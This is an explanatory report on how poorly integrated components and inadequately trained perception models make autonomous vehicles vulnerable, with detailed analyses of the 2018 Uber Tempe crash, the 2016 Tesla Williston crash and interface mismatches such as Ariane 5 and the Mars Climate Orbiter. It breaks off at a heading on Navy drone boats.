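# Vulnerabilities from poorly integrated components and inadequately trained machine learning in autonomous systems

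## What an autonomous system is made of and what counts as a vulnerability

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each one. Self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and uncrewed boats are familiar examples. Ordinary automated machines perform a predefined set of tasks. According to *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, by Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, autonomous systems differ because they make decisions independently and adapt to unforeseen changes. This also means that no human operator is there to compensate when something malfunctions.

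An autonomous system is assembled from components, which are parts with their own function and often their own supplier, such as a laser sensor, a program that finds objects in images, or a brake controller. The integrator is the organisation that joins them into one system and is responsible for how it behaves. Many of the software components are now learned models, whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules an engineer wrote. Components can be built on conflicting assumptions about one another, and a learned model can be used in conditions for which its training did not prepare it. Both weaknesses cause accidents, and attackers can exploit them.

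### A pedestrian in the driving pipeline

For more than two decades, most developers arranged driving software as a pipeline, in which each stage uses the output of earlier stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists the usual stages as sensing, localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control, with tracking between perception and prediction in most cars.

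The sensors respond first. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, returns a small cluster of points in three dimensions. The cameras record a patch of colour and texture, and are the sensors that can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. Radar measures how fast something is moving and works through rain, fog or dust that would hide it from a camera. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives these different strengths as the robotaxi company's reason for using all three. At this point the system has only points, pixels and echoes, and has not yet identified a pedestrian.

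Localisation works out where the car is by combining satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel rotation with a detailed map. The system uses the car's position to place a pedestrian on the map, so an error of a metre in the car's position can make it place someone who is in the road on the pavement.

Perception turns the raw signals into objects. Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes the details of its interfaces. An interface is what one component passes to another, together with the assumptions about its meaning, units, timing and reliability. Autoware's *Perception* lists the inputs to this stage as the merged point cloud from all the lidars, the camera images, a list of radar objects, the map, and the car's own position and velocity. A detector, normally a learned model, finds the cluster of points or the patch of pixels and labels it a pedestrian, with a probability.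 It does this afresh many times a second. The tracker then links the successive detections, gives them a single identity and estimates a velocity. Autoware's *Perception component design* also describes a module that uses the tracks to keep an object when the detector briefly misses it. Prediction uses the tracked pedestrian and the map to produce several possible future paths.

The planner receives a short record for each detected object. The record contains an identifier, the probability that the object exists, a class with its own probability, a shape, estimates of position, velocity and acceleration with their uncertainty, and predicted paths, each with a confidence value. The class is one of twelve labels, including "car", "pedestrian", "animal" and "unknown", but there is no separate label for a wheelchair user or a child on a scooter. Autoware also sends the planner two cruder inputs,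 the lidar points that do not belong to the ground and a grid marking the areas the sensors cannot see. A pedestrian whom the detector misses may therefore still appear as an unlabelled obstacle. The planner chooses a trajectory, and the controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, shows that drones and ground robots share this basic layout. They differ from cars in which parts they rely on most. Cars need to know which lane they are in, so they rely on detailed maps and on combining many sensors, and they track and predict the movements of other road users. Robots and drones tend to work in places without lanes, where they plan a path to a goal and steer around obstacles their local sensors detect. A drone also depends heavily on its motion sensors to stay level. The low-level controllers in PX4,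 a common drone autopilot, run about 400 times a second, so a false motion reading can reach the motors within milliseconds.

Some newer systems replace several stages with one learned model. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera to controls with a single neural network. Developers make this change partly because of the interfaces between stages. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these interfaces brittle, since engineers may tune a detector to a detection score that has little to do with good planning. They add that "end-to-end" has become a loose term. Many systems called end-to-end still compute objects and maps internally, and differ from the older pipeline mainly in that their developers train all the parts together towards good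 driving.

Waymo has taken a middle course. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large, jointly trained model that still produces explicit objects, plus a separate layer that checks each planned trajectory. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the company's view that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar, and notes that this view also suits the firm with the longest head start. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems on the opposite view, and the question remains open. Autoware 2.0 adds AI planning alongside rule-based planning, with a selector that will check the candidate trajectories, although Autoware's *Architecture design* says the selector does not yet run in the first release. Merging the stages removes some interfaces between software modules but leaves those with the sensors and brakes, and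 it makes more of the vehicle's behaviour depend on training data.

### Who supplies the parts

The self-driving version of Volkswagen's ID. Buzz van combines parts from several companies. Innoviz supplies nine lidars for each vehicle (Innoviz, 2025). Mobileye provides the driving system under an agreement announced in March 2024, which covers software, hardware components and digital maps. The system runs on two independent computers and uses data from 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars. Volkswagen builds the van, and its brand MOIA, the integrator, combines the approved vehicle, Mobileye's system and its own software into a working service, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reported in July 2026 that MOIA was offering free rides in the city with safety operators on board.

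These roles are less distinct than the list suggests. Mobileye joins sensors, maps and software into one system before MOIA receives it, so integration happens at two levels. The same van can also carry a competitor's software. Stumpf reports in *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi* that May Mobility, an American robotaxi company, plans to fit its own driving system to 10,000 of the vans over five years. Each supplier has to establish separately what its software can assume about the van's steering and brakes.

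Data and ready-made models also come from suppliers. Some suppliers collect or label training images, and developers often start from a general model that another organisation trained. For example, the part of Waymo's system that interprets unusual scenes builds on Google's Gemini. Contracts for data and models are hard to write. Based on interviews with people in the car industry, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) found that companies lacked a coherent way to measure how varied a dataset is, and that data collection was often unclear. The study predicted that carmakers and suppliers would move towards joint development, because the older arrangement, in which one side writes requirements and the other delivers to them, works poorly for data.

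Regulators want one party to answer for the whole system. The first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, requires the manufacturer to show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must do this through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It must also run an audited safety management system over the product's full life cycle (UN News, 2026). Its suppliers will hold much of the evidence it needs.

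### Behaviour that comes from data

To make a pedestrian detector, people draw a box around each object in a large set of images and label each box. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize the average error between its outputs and the labels. Nobody writes a rule about what a person looks like. Models that drive learn in a similar way. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers first train the model to reproduce how human drivers steered and used the accelerator. They then refine it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outcomes such as wider safety margins, often in simulations of rare and dangerous situations.

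The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data. Because training reduces average error, the model does best on situations that are common in the data and worse on rare ones. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists other sources of error. The data may have gaps, or some of the boxes may be missing or mislabeled. A model may also rely on a coincidental pattern, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

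The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, light) in which the designers intend the system to operate. The designers specify it in writing, but the training data may not cover it. Distribution shift occurs when the situations a system encounters in use differ from those in training. A system should refuse to drive outside its domain, but checking whether it is inside can require a learned model. The National Academies give the example of a system for motorways in daylight and good weather, which would need computer vision to detect fog, and the computer vision also makes mistakes.

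A brake controller comes with a written specification, such as how much pressure it must apply within how many milliseconds, and the buyer can test the part against it on a bench. For a learned component, the National Academies observe, the specification is the set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible camera image together with every possible lidar scan. Safety then rests on the assumption that the model behaves sensibly between the examples. Buyers can and should still measure accuracy on test images, but the result holds only for images like those in the test. The National Academies would have designers specify how much training data a component needs and along which dimensions it must vary. A buyer could then check the training data against those requirements, if the supplier provided access to it.

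### Faults, failures and vulnerabilities

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the source of the standard vocabulary. It defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's total state that may lead to a later failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. If a car's pedestrian detector was trained on too few images of people at night, that gap in the data is a fault. The low probability the detector gives to a real pedestrian after dark is an error, and if the car then does not brake, that is a failure. Many errors do not lead to failures, because the next frame or another sensor corrects them. The paper also recognizes that a system can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification did not adequately describe the intended function.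 This is always possible with learned components, because their specification is a set of examples.

The same paper defines a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables something external to harm the system. In practice, it is a weakness that an attacker can trigger on purpose, even if it has never caused an accident.

Flashing emergency lights, for example, can make object detectors less reliable at recognizing cars. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) started from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines. They fitted blue and red lights to a white Honda Civic, filmed it for 30 seconds with a Tesla Model 3's front camera, and ran common object detectors on the footage. The lights were off for the first half and on for the second. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the object was a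 car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, at times dropping below 0.4 in three of the detectors. Driving software discards detections below a set confidence threshold, so it could miss the car at those moments. The effect was mainly a problem in the dark.

A distracted driver can encounter this weakness by chance when approaching a real ambulance at night. An attacker could exploit the same fault in the detector by buying the same lights online, as the researchers did, and switching them on beside a road, either at random or when a particular car approaches. The fault may not have contributed to the 16 crashes. The researchers acknowledge that they had no access to the detectors in Tesla's cars, and investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. When the researchers reported the finding, Tesla replied that its programme for rewarding people who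 report security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

An attacker can choose when a sensor fails, so statistics on accidental failures can understate the risk from attacks. If a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian once in a thousand encounters, for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million. An attacker who blinds the camera raises that rate to one in a thousand for as long as the blinding lasts, and if the attacker can deceive both sensors, the calculation no longer applies. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, find that extra sensors help against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows a particular sensor and targets it. However, Zhang and colleagues, who trace errors through a vehicle using a diagram called the System Error Propagation Graph, stress that fooling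 one component does not guarantee harm. The false signal has to persist through the combination with other sensors and every later stage before it changes what the vehicle does.

### Why each weakness makes the other worse

A false signal gets further the more each component relies on the one before it. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and in driving software an engineer may accept that dependence by editing a settings file. Autoware's tracker takes up to twelve streams of detections, some of which can come from other companies' detectors. For each stream, the integrator sets whether the tracker can trust the existence probability, size, class and orientation of a detection, and whether a detection may start a new track.

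An integrator might test a purchased detector by day, find it reliable and turn on all of these settings. They are sound for daylight, but on a wet night the detector's probabilities may no longer be well calibrated, even though its messages keep the same format. A probability of 0.99 is well calibrated if statements given that probability prove true 99 times in a hundred. The National Academies note that engineers can calibrate a model only with data that closely resembles what it will meet in use. Autoware's object message has fields for existence, class, motion and shape, but none for the conditions in which the detector was trained, so the tracker handles the night-time probabilities in the same way as the daytime ones.

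A gap in training can make a reasonable assumption about the detector's output false, and later stages that rely on that assumption then act on the detector's mistake. A system designed to allow for such mistakes would perform better with the same detector. The National Academies suggest that a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights. But the planner can respond this way only if it receives information about the detector's uncertainty, and a model that is wrong with high confidence gives no sign of uncertainty. An attacker who finds an input that causes a confident error does not have to defeat each later stage separately, because the integrator has already set those stages to accept the detector's output.

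## The 2018 Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software, which made Uber the integrator. The software was driving, and an Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

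The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the software's log of how it labelled Herzberg and where it predicted she would go. The report shows that the perception system never recognized her as a pedestrian, and that components relied on one another for things they did not provide.

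The car was inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which Uber allowed it to operate. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was on a route that Uber had mapped. Uber tested there at up to 45 mph, by day and by night.

### How the software predicted a path

Uber's system had one lidar on the roof, eight radars and a set of cameras. When they picked up an object, the software labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal that depended on the label and from the object's tracking history (the places where the sensors had already located it).

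The software usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and counted it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. It gave pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk, because Uber's engineers had made no provision for people who cross elsewhere. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the investigators' technical file on the crash, the software could still project such a person's path from their measured velocity, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

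Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. A single position gives neither speed nor direction, so the software at first treated a relabelled object as stationary or, at best, as following its lane. Path prediction therefore depended on steady labels, but that night the perception stage kept changing them.

### From first detection to impact

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
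|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
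| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected Herzberg first and estimated her speed. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, but the software treated this detection as a new object with no history or velocity. Its rules for combining sensor data favoured some sensors over others and gave more weight to recent detections. All later labels in the log came from the lidar. Video from Uber's forward camera shows her only from about two seconds before impact.

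For the next few seconds, the software alternated between two wrong predictions. Each time it changed her label, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept a label long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, although she was walking steadily across the road from the median towards the car's lane.

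At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software again classified her as a stationary "other", and the planner produced a path around her to the right, the direction she was walking. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), which uses the crash to illustrate how hard it is to trace a driving failure to its source, notes that a plan made for a static object could not work once she moved closer. At 1.2 seconds, the path around her was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

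Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software would first suppress braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the software sounded no alert at the start of it. Afterwards, the software would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

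The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was going 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because its software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently. The NTSB accepted that a short pause might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but it objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake once a collision had become unavoidable.

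### Distances and braking limits

The car was travelling at 19.8 metres per second at first detection. At that speed it covers about 111 metres in 5.6 seconds, close to the gap of 350 feet (107 metres) the NTSB gives. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², that is about 28 metres, so the car had roughly four times the distance it needed to stop.

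The figure of 28 metres assumes that the brakes reach full strength at once. Under Uber's other limit, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². The car would then have needed about 41 metres to stop, and would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the software still predicted that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

When the software registered the emergency, about 23 metres remained. Stopping from 43.2 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres, even if the brakes reach that rate instantly. Tempe police calculated that the car itself could brake harder, averaging 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that stretch of road, which would stop it in about 21 metres under the same assumption.

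Braking could still have softened the impact. By the same simple arithmetic, full braking at 7 m/s² from that point would have lowered the impact speed to roughly 15 mph, compared with about 34 mph under the slow build-up that Uber required. Removing the one-second pause would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also let the brakes come on faster.

### Why Volvo's own braking was off

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, Volvo's automatic emergency braking system, which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists. The system was active when a person drove the car but was switched off whenever Uber's software took control.

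Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons for disabling City Safety, Volvo's automatic braking system. The radars of the two companies' systems used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo had also built the brake module for a car with one automatic braking system, so the module was not designed to rank commands from two. This problem can arise wherever controllers from different suppliers share the same brakes. Disabling City Safety avoided the conflict, but Uber's software lacked some of its abilities, such as braking to soften a collision that it could not prevent.

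Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done. Its engineers used the car's known position and speed and varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle to create 20 scenarios. The system detected her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 scenarios because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

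The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The sensor assumption is more doubtful, because Uber's forward camera did not record her until she was about 40 metres away. Volvo's camera, a separate unit, may have performed better or worse in the dark. The NTSB says City Safety could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began.

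A physical test supports the general result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar view five months after the crash. Its chief research officer, David Zuby, said that Volvo's system would have prevented or mitigated the collision (Claims Journal, 2018). City Safety would therefore probably have made the crash less severe and might have prevented it, although the figure of 17 in 20 is not a measured success rate.

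### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to her own phone, which was streaming a television programme and distracted her throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards where she had put it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash.

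The Board also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks and supervised its operators poorly, and had done too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people watch over a machine that seldom fails. Herzberg had crossed the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department had not adequately overseen automated vehicle testing.

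The operator had driven the same loop 73 times, according to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. A second employee had sat beside the driver until autumn 2017, when Uber moved to one operator per car. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Uber's design relied on the operator to act in an emergency, but it gave her no signal until 0.2 seconds before impact.

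The NTSB treated software errors as something to expect in a system under development, and criticized Uber for having too few safeguards against them. Some accounts instead reduce the crash to a single software fault. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, for example, says that, in the Board's view, the lost tracking history ultimately caused the collision. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

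Uber also had reason to expect pedestrians in the middle of the road. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this, partly with motorized dummies on a closed track, but its software made no provision for it. There was little sign of this problem in Uber's crash record. In the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars, the test car had struck something only twice, a bent bollard and a parked car. The repeated driving did not show that the software could cope with people crossing away from crosswalks.

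### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. Its internal audit had recommended an independent system that would brake when a collision was imminent, and Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's software drove. The companies had resolved both incompatibilities within nine months, by moving Uber's radars to a different frequency and working out rules for which system's braking command took priority.

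Uber also changed the driving software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block. Uber removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and raised from 5 to 20 m/s³ the limit on how fast braking could increase. At the new limit, braking reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.

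Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. This is evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash, but weaker evidence that the new software was safe, because the engineers already knew the scene it had to handle. Uber also reported that false alarms did not increase without the pause, but only at speeds of up to 25 mph, and the Tempe car had been travelling at almost 45. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

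### Poor training or poor design rules

The NTSB gives three reasons why the software mispredicted Herzberg's path. It could not identify her as a pedestrian, it ignored the tracking history of objects whose labels changed, and it had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The second and third come from rules engineers wrote. The first looks like a training failure, since a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road combines features that may seldom have appeared together in the training data.

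However, the investigators did not establish that training was at fault. Neither the accident report nor the technical file describes the data used to train Uber's perception models, how many people pushing bicycles it contained, or the models' confidence in each label. The Board also gives two explanations for the wrong labels. In one passage, it says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not account for such people. That would make the wrong label a result of a design decision. Elsewhere, it says identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, which points to the limits of the model.

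The faults also depended on one another, so better training or a better rule alone might have been enough. If the software had labelled her a pedestrian throughout, it could have projected her path from her velocity, even without a rule for crossing away from a crosswalk. If it had kept her earlier positions, several seconds of sideways movement might have revealed the danger despite the wrong labels.

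Uber's repeat of the crash in simulation cannot separate the causes, because the newer software contained all of the changes at once, along with others unrelated to the crash. That would require replaying the same sensor data with one change at a time, for example retaining the tracking history but keeping the old perception models. The NTSB's account of the crash includes no such comparison. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* argues for automating "what-if" questions of this kind, since a driving log holds too much data for engineers to work through by hand.

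## Conflicting assumptions between suppliers' components

The brake module in the Tempe car could not rank commands from two braking systems, but it was not defective. A specification describes how a part behaves under the conditions its supplier assumed, so a system can fail even when every component meets its specification.

DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021) observe in *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* that integration can change a system's behavior in ways that expose security weaknesses. They also describe an operating-system kernel that evaluators certified near the top of a seven-level security scale. The evaluation covered only a small portion of an operating system and left out the device drivers, applications and hardware, any of which could undermine the kernel in a real robot.

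### What one part requires and another guarantees

Engineers can describe these failures with assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from the formal verification of computer programs. Each component has a contract consisting of an assumption, *A*, about its input and a guarantee, *G*, about its output that holds if the input satisfies *A*. If the input does not satisfy *A*, the contract places no limit on the output, so the component can do something dangerous and still meet its specification.

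Suppose component C supplies B's input. The connection is sound if every output that C's guarantee permits also satisfies B's assumption (*G*(C) ⊆ *A*(B)). The gap is the set of outputs that C's guarantee permits but B's assumption excludes. For example, a planner might need obstacle positions that are no more than 100 milliseconds old, while the detector's supplier guarantees delivery within 150 milliseconds. Both parts pass their own bench tests. On a quiet road, the detector takes 80 milliseconds and the car drives well. At a crowded junction, it takes 130 milliseconds, which is within the supplier's guarantee but too late for the planner. The integrator can close the gap by using a faster detector or a planner that tolerates older positions.

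The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, failed because a motion-sensing unit reused from the older Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's horizontal speed. The unit had worked well on Ariane 4. Its software converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and the value became too large. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after such an error, and so did the identical backup. The guidance computer read the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles, and the rocket broke apart less than a minute after lift-off.

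Contracts are harder to write for learned components. A supplier can usually offer only a statistical guarantee, for example that a detector finds 99 per cent of pedestrians within 60 metres on a particular set of test images. The planner's designers may have assumed it finds all of them. The integrator also has to compare the supplier's test images with the places where the vehicle will drive.

Two components can also each depend on how the other behaves. A detector may need the camera to stay nearly level, which requires the controller not to brake too sharply, but the controller brakes sharply when the detector reports an obstacle late. Each component can pass its own test while the two together make a late detection worse.

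### Units, directions and clocks

A mismatch of units destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. Lockheed Martin's ground software calculated the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but NASA's navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor, and the spacecraft flew too deep into the atmosphere. The written interface specification required metric units, but Lockheed Martin's software did not follow it, and nobody caught the error in the months the spacecraft took to reach Mars.

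Coordinate frames can conflict even when both suppliers follow their documentation. The drone autopilot PX4 measures position along axes that point north, east and down. ROS (the Robot Operating System), a widely used set of software for connecting robot components, by convention uses east, north and up. A drone 10 metres above its starting point therefore has a vertical coordinate of −10 in PX4 and +10 in ROS, and a heading of zero means north in PX4 and east in ROS. Standard bridging software converts between the two, but an integrator who writes a custom connection and forgets the conversion can turn a command to climb into a command to descend.

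Mistakes about time are harder to see. One supplier may define a message's timestamp as the start of a measurement, and another as its end. A lidar that rotates ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds for each sweep, so these two definitions differ by 100 milliseconds. The resulting error in an object's position is the closing speed multiplied by the offset. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, this gives

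30 m/s × 0.1 s = 3 m.

If the software treats the older measurement as current, it places the object 3 metres farther away than it is. This error is small compared with the braking distance, which is about 64 metres from that speed for a car that slows at 7 m/s². It causes more difficulty in sensor fusion, which combines the outputs of several sensors into one estimate of which objects are where. If the camera's timestamps are right and the lidar's are wrong, one oncoming car appears in two places 3 metres apart. The tracker may then track it as two cars or reject one of the detections.

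The vehicle's own turning also shifts the measured position of stationary objects. A car turning at 20 degrees a second rotates 2 degrees in 100 milliseconds. For an object 50 metres away, this causes a sideways error of about 1.7 metres, roughly half the width of a lane.

A constant offset can go unnoticed because it leaves estimates of speed correct. The tracker divides the distance between two detections by the difference between their timestamps, so a constant offset cancels out. A varying offset makes the estimated speed wrong. If a sensor takes two measurements 100 milliseconds apart but their timestamps are only 80 milliseconds apart, an object that moved 3 metres appears to travel at 37.5 metres per second instead of 30.

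*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a timing fault from Autoware. The program compared the timestamps of two messages, one from the vehicle's own perception and one from an external source. When the perception message was too old, the program deleted the external signals instead of the outdated perception signals. The repair replaced one variable name with another.

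### Labels, scores and commands

Two components can exchange a label correctly but define it differently. KITTI, a widely used collection of driving images, labels a cyclist and the bicycle as one object, while COCO, a general image collection, labels them separately. A detector trained on COCO will therefore report a person and a bicycle in almost the same place. If the team that built the prediction software worked with KITTI's labels, the software may classify the person as a pedestrian and predict a walking pace for someone riding at 25 km/h.

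Confidence scores can also mean different things in different components. Autoware's object message stores the probabilities of existence and class separately, but many detectors multiply them into a single score. Suppose a detector assigns a probability of 0.98 to there being an object on the road, and 0.5 each to the object being a pedestrian or a cyclist. Its score is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. An integrator who copies that score into the existence field and discards everything below 0.5 removes an object to which the detector assigned a 0.98 probability of existence.

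Commands from two controllers can also conflict. For braking, a simple rule is to apply the stronger command, although the vehicle then also brakes for false alarms from either controller. No such rule exists for steering. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, each plan may be safe, but averaging them would send the vehicle straight into the obstacle. The integrator has to decide in advance which controller takes priority and how to signal to the other that it has been overridden. Otherwise, the overridden controller may keep correcting for a movement it did not command.

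### Tesla, Mobileye and the 2016 crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The crash killed the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed, and neither it nor the driver braked. The car's camera used a chip and image-recognition software from Mobileye. Tesla, as the integrator, combined Mobileye's output with radar and its own software.

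The two companies soon disagreed in public about what the component could do. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Mobileye replied that the automatic emergency braking of that generation was for avoiding rear-end collisions, and that its products would not detect vehicles crossing from the side until 2018. Tesla answered that its own braking logic could respond to any obstacle in the car's path that the radar confirmed. It said the car did not brake because the high trailer had resembled an overhead road sign on radar.

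These statements are compatible. Mobileye had guaranteed detection of vehicles seen from behind, while drivers could switch on Autopilot wherever it detected suitable lane markings, including on highways with crossing traffic. Tesla's added logic was supposed to cover more cases, but it also had to ignore overhead signs, and it treated the trailer as an overhead sign.

The NTSB concluded in 2017 that the car's systems were not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path. It said the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. Autopilot's design contributed, because it let the driver disengage for long periods and use it in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against.

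By then the partnership had ended. Mobileye said it had warned Tesla about hands-free use before the product's release. Tesla said Mobileye had objected to Tesla's development of its own vision software. The dispute was partly commercial, so neither account is a neutral record of what Mobileye had told Tesla. Tesla has long since replaced Mobileye's software with its own. This removed the boundary between suppliers, but not the need to decide which roads the system may operate on.

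### Updates that change another component's input

Components that work together can also become incompatible when one supplier releases a new version. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), by Garcia and colleagues, reports that the errors that stopped Autoware from compiling largely involved changes to software it depended on. New versions of ROS, for example, required major changes to Autoware. Such faults can take a lot of work to fix, but they are easy to notice because the program does not compile.

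A retrained detector can cause a failure that is harder to notice, because the format of its messages stays the same. The new version may detect more pedestrians overall but give those on dark roads a confidence score of 0.45, where the old version gave 0.55. If the tracker discards detections below 0.5, these pedestrians will be missing from the planner's input. This can happen even when the supplier correctly reports that accuracy has improved and nobody has changed the tracker.

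The data reaching a model can also change when a prototype becomes a product. In *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021), an operations specialist said that prototypes often received data through a long chain of preparation steps. On the deployed machine, the data came straight from the sensor, so engineers had to rebuild those steps on board, with many chances to get one wrong.

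### The Navy's drone boats

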